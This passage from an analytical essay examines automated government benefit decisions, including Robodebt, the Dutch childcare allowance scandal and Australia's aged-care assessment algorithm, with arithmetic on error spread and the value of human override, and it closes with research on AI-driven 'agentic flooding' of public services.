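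The Sixth Circuit took a narrower view in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023). By then the district judge had refused to let the case proceed as a class action, leaving four individual plaintiffs. The agency had accused all four after their benefits ended, sent questionnaires and notices, and taken money only months or years later. They could have appealed in the meantime. *Goldberg v. Kelly* concerned ending current payments, and no earlier case clearly established that Michigan's procedure was unlawful when applied to past payments. The court therefore granted immunity to the two remaining agency officials without deciding whether the forms violated due process. Claims against two contractors were still pending.

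This distinction is reasonable as a matter of precedent, and officials should not have to pay damages for breaking a rule that no court had stated. But someone who has left the system may not discover a debt until the time to appeal has passed, whereas a person whose benefit stops will notice within weeks. The months before collection protect a former recipient only if she knows about the debt.

In *Bauserman*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process under Michigan's constitution, because no other adequate remedy existed. The majority assumed the allegations were true and did not decide whether the agency had broken the law. Two of the three dissenters argued that only the legislature could create such a remedy. The state eventually agreed to a $20 million settlement, according to University of Michigan STPP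 (2024).

### Which protections mattered most

The agency's duty to prove when a person earned the money provided most of the protection. It helps even people who never receive a letter, because the agency has to establish the debt whether or not they respond. If 100 people have false debts and only 40 of them make contact, as in the Robodebt pilots, a perfect letter and a fair hearing can save at most 40. Requiring fortnightly evidence can protect the other 60. Michigan's reasons for its reversals also support this, since 72% concerned averaging and 22.5% depended on new or overlooked information.

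Notice gave claimants a chance to explain why their claims differed from payroll records. An employer can report what someone earned in a given week, but not why she wrote a different number on her claim. A parent who mistakenly reported her take-home pay may look the same in the data as a fraudster who hid a job. The agency therefore has to ask before it imposes a penalty, and has to state the accusation clearly enough for an honest person to answer it. Bauserman's case shows that it must also stop collecting until it has considered the answer. The Australian commission similarly recommended that staff not pursue a disputed debt unless a law expressly allows it.

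An agency still needs a way to deal with people who don't reply, or they could avoid a debt by ignoring their post. When HMRC gets no reply about a current child benefit claim, it has some reason to suspend payment, because every further week may add to the loss. A past overpayment is a fixed sum, so the agency loses very little by waiting a few more weeks to obtain an employer's records. It should therefore seek other evidence rather than treat the lack of a reply as proof of the debt.

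### Whether payslips for every case were affordable

One objection is that no government could collect payslips for hundreds of thousands of people. Employers dislike such requests and, as Michigan found, often ignore them. If enforcing a debt requires this much proof, some people will keep money they were not entitled to.

The older Australian process did not require payslips in every case, though. Suppose an officer can read a file for A$10, contact the person for another A$30, and get records from an employer for another A$150. Of 100 discrepancies, the officer can explain 30 from the file and 40 more by contacting people. Only the last 30 require employers' records, so the total cost is A$7,600, or A$76 a case. Requesting employers' records for all 100 would cost A$15,000.

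The government could also have afforded proper checks if its forecast had been right. It expected to save A$1.1 billion from 866,857 reviews, or about A$1,270 each. Even at A$200 a review, the checks would have used only 16% of that.

The forecast was wrong because officials overestimated both the number and the size of the debts. The commission thought that the roughly 20,000 files reviewed each year had probably already yielded most of the money. Many of the remaining debts may have been too small to be worth collecting. A small discrepancy is better left alone if proving the debt would cost more than it would recover. Without that proof, the scheme could look profitable only by counting money that people did not owe.

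Removing the checks also saved less labour than officials had hoped. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries. Excluding refunds, the two settlements total about A$660 million, or more than A$1,700 for each of the 381,000 people refunded. At an assumed A$60 an hour, that would have paid for almost 29 hours of an official's time on each case.

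## Human judgement and the power to override

Twenty-nine hours of an official's time would have helped a Robodebt recipient only if the official could also change the result. An override is an official's power to replace a system's result in a particular case. It requires both legal authority and software that lets the official enter a different amount.

One use of an override is to adapt a general rule to a case its drafters did not foresee. Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that lawmakers must write in general terms and so will sometimes get a case wrong, and that a judge should then decide as the lawmaker would have done had he known the facts. Suppose Joan Pickett misses her SNAP interview because a flood has closed the road. Software that refuses her claim has worked as designed, so an official who wants to help her needs authority to depart from the rule.

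The other use of an override is to stop a plainly wrong result. If someone types an extra zero and the software credits Pickett with $30,000 a month from packing fruit, the official has to notice the mistake but doesn't need an exception to the rule. An agency's staff can therefore be attentive but lack authority, as in the Netherlands and Australian aged care, or have full authority but fail to notice mistakes.

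### The Dutch all-or-nothing rule

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim an allowance that covers most of their childcare costs if their income is low. The tax authority pays it in advance, based on the parents' estimates, and calculates the final amount after the year ends. Parents pay the rest of the bill and must be able to prove they did.

For years the tax authority held that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share had no right to any of the allowance, so a family could lose a year's allowance over a missing receipt. The law on income-related benefits also made parents liable for any overpayment in full, and officials took this to mean they could not reduce a debt, however harsh it was.

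Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, the allowance covers €10,000 of that, and a parent can prove that she paid €11,400 in total. That is 95% of the bill, so a proportional rule would entitle her to €9,500 and she would repay €500. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she had to repay the full €10,000. If the tax authority decided that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, it also refused her an ordinary payment plan.

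*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), a Dutch parliamentary committee's 2020 report, found that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and it blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. Fraud investigators who suspected a childcare agency had stopped the allowances of whole groups of its customers. They assumed that 80% of these customers were in the wrong, so even by their own estimate one family in five would lose its allowance without having done anything wrong. The government resigned a month after the report came out.

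Parents appealed and mostly lost. Until October 2019, the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for benefit cases, upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law and overturned some district judges who had tried a milder one. It sometimes ruled on incomplete files because the tax authority had withheld documents. It then reversed its position, ruling that the authority could consider what a parent had actually paid and weigh the consequences before reclaiming the money. In a 2021 review of its own judgments, the court acknowledged that it had kept to the strict line for too long.

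Parliament had not rewritten the relevant provisions before the 2019 ruling. The same text had apparently always left room for proportionality, and for years officials had treated parents harshly because they wrongly believed the law required it. This interpretation, rather than the software, was the obstacle to leniency. A caseworker who read a parent's file and thought the debt was absurd had no recognised power to reduce it, and if the parent appealed, the judges thought they had no such power either.

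From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to score families' benefit applications for risk, and sent those with high scores to an official to examine. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the official was not told why a score was high. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that using whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as one of the model's indicators was unlawful and discriminatory. In 2018 the tax authority had also kept records of dual nationality for about 1.4 million people, which it did not need to assess claims. The regulator fined it €2.75 million in 2021.

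A family's expected loss is the chance of being checked, times the chance that the check finds a paperwork error, times the amount reclaimed. Suppose the authority checks 2% of Dutch families and 10% of foreign ones, and 10% of each group have made a small error. If the authority reclaims €10,000 for an error, the expected loss is €20 for a Dutch family and €100 for a foreign one. If a proportional rule cuts the amount to €500, the losses fall to €1 and €5. That greatly reduces the harm but leaves foreign families five times as exposed. An unbiased model without a proportional rule would still leave some families with ruinous debts for trivial errors, so the Netherlands needed both changes.

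Parliament amended the benefits law in 2020 so that the authority could take account of hardship. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and offers each at least €30,000. A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law", 2024), warned that the same thing could happen again. A power to make exceptions for hardship will not help if officials and judges still believe they should hardly ever use it.

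### How Arkansas took judgement away from nurses

Nurses in Arkansas used to visit disabled people on Medicaid and decide how many hours of home care each one needed. In 2016 the state kept the visits but gave the decision to an algorithm. An assessor asked a long list of questions, and the software used some of the answers to place the person in a category with a fixed number of hours. *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (Colin Lecher, The Verge, 2018) describes the case of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needed help to get out of bed and to eat. She had received 56 hours a week. The software gave her 32, and the assessor could not change the number.

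The state argued that nurses had treated similar people differently and that an algorithm would be more objective. The algorithm was more uniform, but it also applied its mistakes uniformly. During litigation it emerged that the software had failed to account properly for diabetes and had miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. A nurse in Dobbs's home could have seen, without knowing anything about the code, that 32 hours would leave her without help for much of the day, but the state had given up that check.

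A state judge stopped the use of the algorithm in 2018, because the agency had not given the public proper notice of the change.

### Australia's aged-care algorithm

Australia adopted a very similar design for a much larger programme. Since 1 November 2025, its Integrated Assessment Tool has determined how much government-funded help an older person gets at home under the Support at Home scheme. An assessor visits or calls the person and records her health, mobility and circumstances. An algorithm then sets a funding level based on what she can do, how far other help already meets her needs, and any complications that make her case harder than others like it. The official who signs the decision must accept that level. A separate algorithm assigns her a priority in the queue.

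Assessors had expected to be able to override the tool. HelloCare (2025) reported that guidance issued in May 2025 let them accept or adjust its results, and the software had a button for doing so. Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law show how this changed. On the eve of the launch, officials planned to ring the organisations that employ assessors and tell them about a new edition of the manual, due out the same day. Assessors could still override the tool to recommend residential care or short-term help, such as end-of-life care, but they could no longer change a person's level of ongoing home support, for instance from level 3 to level 4.

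The department's reason was that the Aged Care Rules 2025 set prescriptive criteria for each level, which it read as allowing no other result. It also planned to monitor how often assessors used the override and to raise inappropriate use with their employers as part of managing their contracts, though it promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first. It prepared an answer for staff who asked how they could trust the result now that the department was "removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The answer was that assessors still used their judgement when they filled in the tool, and that the algorithm was based on data from more than 22,000 assessments.

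Those data came from a three-month trial in 2023. The consultancy Taylor Fry, which reviewed them for the department, mainly considered whether they were good enough to build a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. It noted that a person might still make the final decision, and did not examine whether the system would work well enough if no one did. It also urged the department to validate the data further. Fewer than 3% of participants, at most about 660 people, had completed the depression scale, probably because assessors used it only when they saw signs of depression. Assessors had also made very little use of the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial. The trial therefore supported removing the override less strongly than the department's answer suggested.

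Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that 989 people asked for a review after the tool became mandatory, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024-25 under the old system. Of the reviews decided on the merits by early June 2026, officials upheld 92 results and changed 132, or 59%. This is not the tool's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a bad result. The number of requests also doesn't show that nearly everyone else got the right level, because many frail people will not write to the department within the 28 days allowed.

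The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the report found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that the law gave assessors no authority to replace a result they considered clinically inappropriate. The public could not tell how answers led to results, which made the tool a "technological black box". The report also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission, one to explain automated decisions and open them to review, and the other to have a body audit them.

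The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often it gave people the wrong level, so we cannot calculate Δp for an override. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* suggests that the algorithm may give people systematically less than experts would, but notes that nobody has studied how well these assessments predict the services people need.

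In its defence, the department cited the 2023 trial and over 200,000 assessments in 2024-25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations were about earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department's better argument is about fairness. Funding is limited, so when one assessor is generous, less is left for people whose assessors are strict. A common standard should give the same help to people with the same needs, wherever they live and however forcefully their families argue.

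This is a good reason to have an algorithm and to limit overrides, but not to ban them. Two people who gave the same answers may have different needs because the questions missed something, and giving them the same money then only looks consistent. The department already relies on assessors' judgement for the answers themselves, so it has only moved the inconsistency to an earlier stage, where it is harder to see.

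The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing officials to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only noted this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. Liao explains that this process lets assessors change the inputs, but the algorithm still determines the funding. Changing the inputs could correct a wrong answer, but it will not help a person whose answers are accurate and whose result is still absurd. It may also tempt an assessor to exaggerate someone's immobility to get them the right level of funding, which would corrupt the data the department uses to improve the tool.

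The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of that year. An opposition bill would go further and let qualified assessors vary the results. Yesil (2026) reports in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* that a Senate committee has also called for an override.

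### Cancellations without the decision the law required

The Targeted Compliance Framework, an older Australian scheme, failed in a different way, because the law gave officials discretion but the software gave them no way to use it. The scheme penalises job seekers who miss compulsory tasks such as appointments and job applications. After repeated failures they enter a "penalty zone", where the next failure costs them one week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. On the third, they lose the benefit and must wait four weeks before it can start again.

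Until April 2022, the law said officials "must" impose the penalty if someone had persistently failed to meet the requirements and had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may". The explanatory material gave the example of a person who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day. She may have no good excuse for being late, but cancelling her income would be excessive.

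According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an official still decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official recorded that they did not, the software immediately cancelled their payment. Nobody asked whether cancellation was appropriate, the question Parliament had just added. By July 2024, when the employment department paused these cancellations, 964 people had lost their payments this way. Another 45 lost theirs after the pause through automated cancellations under a related provision.

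Staff took part in each of the 964 decisions but did not ask the last question the law required. An auditor who checked only whether staff were involved would have passed the system.

The department believed that the amendment only described existing practice, so it did not change the software or the procedures. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew the cancellations were automatic. The lawyers, who had not designed the new wording to support automation, assumed that the policy staff understood what it meant. The same 2022 act required the head of the department to establish a framework to protect people who used its digital services, but more than three years later there was still no framework.

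The lowest standard rate of the benefit in 2025 was about A$715 a fortnight, so a four-week loss came to at least A$1,430. If the missing step, an extra question, took an official half an hour at A$60 an hour, it would cost A$30. The step would therefore cover its cost if it spared about one person in 48 that loss. This counts only the lost payments, which probably understates the harm to people below the poverty line.

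In June 2025 the consultancy Deloitte found the software behind Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework so unstable that the firm could give no assurance about the decisions it produced. The Commonwealth Ombudsman later recommended that cancellations not resume until the department had fixed the errors and had systems to ensure that future cancellations would be lawful. A second report, the Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), examined how the government was compensating for the errors and supervising the private companies that make many of the earlier decisions. The Point (2026) reported that the government then announced A$44 million for the framework, most of it for human decision-makers who would consider people's circumstances.

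The department decided to resume cancellations from 26 October 2026. It cited "necessary IT changes" and better guidance and training (Brookes, 2026, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*). The Antipoverty Centre objected that the department had not shown how it would avoid more unlawful decisions, and pointed to more than 80,000 cancellations in a single year before the pause (Antipoverty Centre, 2026, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*). That number is far higher than the Ombudsman's 964 because it covers cancellations connected with compulsory activities generally, not only those for persistent failures.

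If all 80,000 cases needed half an hour of an official's attention, the reviews would take 40,000 hours a year, or about 25 full-time staff. The government can afford this. It is harder to predict whether the officials will use their own judgement, because someone who has 16 cases a day and a screen that recommends cancellation may simply agree with it.

### Whether reviewers catch a system's mistakes

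Putting a person in the process guarantees little. In Michigan, 44% of fraud findings with staff involvement were reversed. Psychologists have studied the reason since aviation became heavily automated. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored a simulated flight with or without an automated aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, while those who had to watch the instruments themselves missed only 3%. The students were not officials, but in both their task and the review of benefit decisions, errors are rare enough that looking for them feels pointless.

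*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three studies in the Netherlands. Participants made a decision about teachers' employment contracts after seeing a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first study, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second study, with 904 people, also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants followed a negative prediction more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

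The third study repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and found neither effect. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the publicity had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the study cannot establish it, and we don't know how long such alertness lasts.

These results do not mean that officials are good at catching errors. Participants trusted the algorithm about as much as they trusted an expert, which may still be too much. They also had only one case to consider, with no others waiting and no supervisor counting their decisions.

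The selective trust in the second study is more worrying for benefits than blind trust would be. If a reviewer corrects false accusations only against people she finds sympathetic, the average error rate drops, but the remaining errors fall on the people she trusts least. In a related 2023 experiment by Friso Selten and colleagues, Dutch police officers followed a mock system's recommendations when these matched their own professional intuition, so the recommendations added very little to their judgement. Explaining the recommendations did not change how much the officers trusted them.

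In Allegheny County, child welfare staff see a family's risk score before deciding whether to investigate a report of abuse. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff saw with those they should have seen. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. These were real decisions by experienced workers, which makes the evidence more valuable than a survey. The workers also had the caller's report and other records, so they could judge the family without relying on the score.

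Human override worked much less well in Polish job centres. From 2014, software sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get, and counsellors could change the result. The Panoptykon Foundation, a civil liberties group, reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. Counsellors had little time and some reason to fear questions from their managers. These pressures are a more likely explanation for the low rate than the quality of the software, which was based on a short questionnaire about people's job prospects.

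In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, because an agency can answer any objection to its algorithm by pointing to the official who has the last word, and blame that official when something goes wrong. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that their proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

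Green's argument applies well to Nevada's promise that a person would check every AI-written recommendation on an unemployment appeal. It applies less well to Australian aged care, where the government introduced the algorithm and removed the override, so the lack of human oversight did not stop it from adopting a doubtful system. Green does not propose removing people, and his requirement for evidence would have caught the gap in Taylor Fry's review. But while a government is still collecting that evidence, people are receiving wrong results, and the quickest remedy is an assessor who can see that a woman needs more help. Green warns that the government may then lose interest in repairing the tool. Yesil makes a similar point about the Senate committee's proposal.

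### The case against discretion

Officials with discretion treat like cases differently, sometimes grossly so. Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found in *Refugee Roulette* (2007) that a Colombian asylum applicant in Miami had a 5% chance of success with one immigration judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. No plausible difference between the applicants explains such a gap. A fixed rule, even a mediocre one, would at least have treated them consistently.

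Discretion also allows prejudice to affect decisions. In *Deciding to Discipline*, Sanford Schram and colleagues (2009) gave welfare case managers in Florida descriptions of invented clients who had broken a rule. The managers were more inclined to cut off Black and Hispanic clients when the description included something discreditable, such as an earlier penalty. Dutch officials had plenty of discretion over which families to suspect but believed they had none over how much money to take back. Many parents would have been better off if officials had been free to decide how much to take back but not which families to suspect.

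Removing discretion doesn't reliably remove prejudice. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated that following the algorithm alone in Allegheny County would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated, compared with 9 points under the workers' actual decisions. The smaller gap doesn't prove that the workers made better decisions, because nobody knows the correct rates, but it is evidence against assuming that software is impartial.

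Even unprejudiced reviewers can do more harm than good if the system is accurate. Suppose they correct a share d of wrong results and mistakenly change a share f of right ones. If the system is wrong in a share e of cases, the reduction in the error rate is

e × d − (1 − e) × f

For the clerks in the earlier example, d was 40% and f was 2%, and they corrected far more mistakes than they made because 30% of the matches were wrong. If only 5% were wrong, reviewers with the same rates would correct 200 mistakes in 10,000 cases and make 190, so the agency would pay for 10,000 reviews and end up with ten fewer errors. If the error rate were below about 4.8%, the reviewers would make more mistakes than they corrected.

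An agency can avoid most of this problem by letting reviewers change results only in the claimant's favour. The 190 new errors are then overpayments or undeserved reprieves, and the number of people wrongly deprived can only fall. This costs money, and where a budget is fixed, as in Australian aged care, part of the burden falls on other people in the queue. An agency could set aside a small share of its funds for overrides, so that assessors know roughly how many the budget allows. One-way overrides do not prevent favouritism, since officials may make exceptions mainly for people they like and leave everyone else under the harsher rule.

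### What an override needs in order to work

Officials need a legal power to override the automated result, and they need to know they have it. Dutch officials and judges misread their statute for years, while Australian officials kept following the old version of theirs after Parliament had changed it. The legislation should therefore state plainly that an official may depart from the result and on what grounds. The Ombudsman's proposed test for aged care, "clinically inappropriate", is narrow enough for a second official to check. The software also has to stop and wait for the official's decision. In the Targeted Compliance Framework, this would have meant adding one screen between recording that a person had no excuse and cancelling her payment.

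Reviewers need time and their own information. An official who sees only the score can judge only whether it looks odd. Dutch staff who received high-risk files without reasons were in roughly that position. The Allegheny workers did better because they had heard from the person who made the report. Having reviewers record their own view before they see the system's result would probably help, since they could not then merely agree with it. That takes longer, so an agency might reserve it for decisions that stop someone's income or cut their care.

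An override must not count against the official who uses it. When the Australian health department told assessors' employers that it would monitor overrides, it gave the employers a reason to discourage even justified ones. Some monitoring is necessary, because an official who overrides half her cases may be careless or corrupt. But officials usually have to write a justification when they disagree with the software and can agree with a single click, so a tired official will agree. Asking for written reasons in a random sample of the cases where they agreed would reduce this imbalance with little extra work.

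Agencies should also record each override and the reason for it, just as clerks should record why a data match failed. The aged-care tool repeatedly underestimated how urgently people with motor neurone disease needed help. The government announced a separate priority route for them in June 2026, seven months after the tool became mandatory. If assessors had been able to correct these cases from the start and note the diagnosis, a clerk with a spreadsheet could have found the pattern within weeks. Even without allowing overrides, the department could have collected most of this information by letting assessors tick a box when they disagreed with the tool.

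A record of overrides doesn't show the errors that reviewers missed. To measure those, an agency can slip cases with known errors into the reviewers' ordinary work, as airports do when they send fake weapons through baggage scanners. If reviewers catch 10 of 50 planted errors, then d, the share of errors they catch, is about 20%, and an agency that describes human review as its main protection needs another safeguard.

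## Limits on speed and the role of staff

Before Robodebt, an Australian compliance officer who misunderstood the rules could harm only as many people as she had time to investigate. Nobody designed this limit as a protection. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017) reports that data matching found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year. The department investigated only about 20,000 of the riskiest because it lacked the resources to check the rest by hand. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues, reports that the online system sent about 20,000 letters a week. The department planned 783,000 reviews for 2016-17, about 39 times the number it had previously investigated each year.

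### How far an error spreads

The number of wrong decisions an agency makes before it corrects a fault is

V × e × w

where V is the number of decisions a week, e is the share that are wrong, and w is the number of weeks until the agency corrects the fault. Suppose that one decision in five is wrong and that correction takes ten weeks. An agency that makes 20,000 decisions a year (about 385 a week) will make about 770 wrong ones. An agency that makes 20,000 a week will make 40,000.

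The 20% is an assumption, but the same number came up in the dispute over Robodebt. The department disclosed that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20% an error rate. The department and the Ombudsman objected, with some reason, because a letter that leads to no debt may just be a question the recipient answered. However, many of the debts were false because of averaging, so the share of wrong decisions could have been well above 20%.

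An agency can reduce the damage through any of the three factors:

| | Decisions a week | Error rate | Weeks to correction | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual reviews | 385 | 20% | 10 | 770 |
| Automated reviews | 20,000 | 20% | 10 | 40,000 |
| With a cap | 2,000 | 20% | 10 | 4,000 |
| With fewer errors | 20,000 | 2% | 10 | 4,000 |
| With faster correction | 20,000 | 20% | 1 | 4,000 |

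To get back to 770 wrong decisions at the automated speed, the agency would have to cut its error rate to about 0.4% or correct the fault within a day and a half. Few agencies could do either, but they can combine smaller cuts to speed, error rate and correction time. Halving all three reduces the number of wrong decisions to an eighth.

A cap slows the harm even from mistakes that nobody foresaw. If an agency can make only 50 decisions a week and every one is wrong, it will have harmed at most 500 people after ten weeks. But if nobody corrects the fault, the cap only spreads the same harm over more years.

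Having only enough staff to review the riskiest cases probably also kept the agency's error rate down. To reach 783,000 reviews, the agency had to pursue people against whom it had much weaker evidence.

Under the old limit, the department left 280,000 discrepancies alone each year, and some of them must have been real overpayments. Slowness does more harm when an agency is deciding whether to start paying someone. If Joan Pickett's food benefits arrive a month late because her state has too few caseworkers, the delay protects nobody, so it makes sense to cap only decisions that take money away.

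### HMRC's deliberate cap

A slow start is little help if the agency speeds up before it has learned from the first cases. In 2025 HMRC opened an average of 286 child benefit enquiries a week for the first seven weeks, then 1,438 in the week beginning 15 September and more than 5,000 a week by late October. Claimants had a month to reply to the first letter, so HMRC can have seen only the earliest results when it sped up. Robodebt had also started small, with 1,000 cases in July 2016, before the department opened the system fully that September.

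HMRC opened 9,839 enquiries in the two weeks from 13 October, about 41% of the whole rollout, according to National Audit Office figures, although parents' calls had begun to alert it to the problem. If the share of families who were eligible was the same as in the rest of the rollout, about 5,900 eligible families lost their payments in that fortnight. If HMRC had stayed at 286 enquiries a week for the whole rollout, it would have suspended payments to about 2,400 eligible families instead of 14,156.

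This assumes that HMRC would have noticed the problem just as quickly, which is doubtful because fewer parents would have called. In one week of mid-August, calls amounted to 10% of open enquiries, not far below the 13% of mid-October, but that was 85 calls compared with 2,156 in October. An agency that caps its caseload will get fewer complaints, so it has to look for errors itself.

When HMRC restarted in March 2026 with checks before any suspension, it capped new enquiries at 50 a week, then raised the cap to 100 in the second half of April. A separate team checked the handling of every case, and staff rang and texted claimants to find out whether they understood the process. A new group of managers was to use the results to decide whether to raise the cap further.

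At those rates, HMRC would have opened about 1,400 enquiries by the end of June. By late July it had opened almost three times as many, so it must have sped up considerably while most cases were undecided. Speeding up is less dangerous than it was in 2025 because families now keep their payments while they reply. But the cap was meant to let HMRC learn from the first cases before opening many more.

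### What Robodebt's staff warned about

Employees can also help correct errors sooner, because they see the cases. At least one saw what was wrong with Robodebt before the online system existed. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, worried that the new process could not collect the information needed to investigate a discrepancy and calculate a debt. According to the Attorney-General's Department, she raised this in early 2016 with her supervisor and an internal help desk, then with her director and assistant director.

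In January 2017 the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, assured staff by email that nothing had changed in how it assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor replied that Campbell was being misled. She alleged in her email that the agency was in effect "stealing" from its customers, The Northern Daily Leader reports. Senior officials met Taylor and told her they were considering her suggestions. She retired that July, convinced that nothing would change, according to The Canberra Times.

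Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, also had reservations in 2014 about putting the proposal forward without testing, according to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023). People who made anonymous submissions to the royal commission went further, saying that frontline staff and their bosses knew the debt recovery was illegal (Johnson, 2023). Anonymous claims made years later are hard to test, whereas Taylor put her warnings in writing at the time. The public service union's national secretary said that managers ignored or silenced staff who spoke up, and that some staff were threatened.

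Bad news also did not always reach senior officials in writing. After the 2015 pilots, in which most people did not respond, staff drafted a brief on the results for Campbell, but a general manager decided not to send it. The commission thought either Campbell had heard the results orally and preferred not to have them in writing, or her staff were afraid to tell her. The Australian Public Service Commission later set up a taskforce to support inquiries into officials' conduct. According to SBS, the taskforce's report found that people in the department often saw criticism as delaying government policy.

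Finding a fault early helps only if someone with authority acts on it. Taylor found this one within months of the first reviews, but the government kept relying solely on averaging until November 2019, more than three and a half years after her first warnings.

The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that the agency consult frontline staff on new programs, give them better ways to send feedback, and have senior officials spend time in frontline jobs. These are sensible, but Campbell had already received Taylor's feedback, and none of the proposals requires anyone to pause a program while investigating a warning.

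Relying on temporary workers, as both the Australian department and HMRC did, probably also weakens this protection. People who never worked under the old process are less likely to notice that a check has gone, and people on short contracts have more reason to keep quiet about it.

### Livermore's case for resistance

In The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, the law professor Michael Livermore disputes the usual view that officials should faithfully carry out whatever their superiors decide. Officials argue with each other, demand justifications and delay decisions they oppose. Livermore sees these objections as part of how liberal democracies restrain power, because they protect people against hasty or tyrannical orders, even from an elected government. If an agency replaces its officials with software that simply carries out orders, its leaders need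 fewer people's cooperation, so the state becomes more powerful and fewer people control it.

Livermore calls this "algoarchy", and contrasts it with "algocracy", in which algorithms support institutions that people still run. Better algorithms will not prevent algoarchy, and he expects them to make it harder to resist, because agencies will want to use them for more decisions. Having a person approve each decision is not enough either. Workers who click "approve" alone in their cubicles have formal control, but Livermore wants institutions in which officials can argue and push back.

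Robodebt supports part of this argument. Taylor understood what the new process lacked because she knew how compliance officers had worked before. But employing people who can object doesn't guarantee that their objections will succeed. The department had thousands of employees throughout Robodebt, and its leaders ignored the ones who objected.

HMRC's experience counts against Livermore more directly. At a workshop in May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy officials decided to drop the early payroll check and lengthen the form. HMRC told the auditors that these employees had felt empowered to decide this themselves. An internal review later found that such decisions had needed more senior scrutiny. In this case, following the pilot's procedure would have protected families better than letting staff change it.

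Another objection is that officials can obstruct lawful policy. Caseworkers who can delay debt letters because they oppose a crackdown can just as easily delay applications for a new benefit they oppose, and voters cannot remove them. Livermore accepts that resistance can turn into corruption. He thinks Albania's plan to have an AI system choose government suppliers may be defensible because corruption there is a recognised problem. He distinguishes an official who steers a contract to a relative from one whose contracts help bring a new community into politics. The officials awarding the contracts would have to make this distinction themselves, and it is hard to make.

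The objection is convincing against secret delay, which nobody can review and which can defeat a lawful policy altogether. It is much weaker against what Taylor did. She told her superiors openly what she thought was wrong, and they could have answered her or asked a lawyer. If a policy is lawful, answering a concern like hers delays it by a few days.

### When claimants use AI agents

Difficult forms and legal language have long limited how many people claim benefits or appeal. AI can now do much of the reading and form-filling for them. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines "agentic flooding" as a surge in requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a government service. The paper counts ordinary chatbots as agents because most can use tools such as web search.

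Flooding can be quantitative, meaning more requests, or qualitative, meaning longer or more complicated ones. The type of flooding affects which remedies work. A limit of one appeal per person would reduce the number of appeals but not shorten the letters of more than 4,000 pages that some German social courts have received.

Schmitz and colleagues searched for cases in 12 countries. They used language models to find and screen 2,288 candidate services, and people checked the results. They included a case only if AI could plausibly make requests easier, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. They found 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions, nine of them in benefits and social protection. About 90% involved more complex requests, 60% involved more requests, and half involved both. In 87% of cases, AI made sophisticated legal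 text easy to produce, while people usually handled the rest of the process themselves.

This is good evidence that officials in many places are seeing AI-written submissions, but weaker evidence that AI caused their backlogs. Only 25 of the cases have figures over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT came out in 2022. An understaffed agency may also find it convenient to blame AI. Schmitz and colleagues make no claim about how much of the demand AI caused. They think they have probably missed many cases, because an AI-completed form with short fields looks like any other form.

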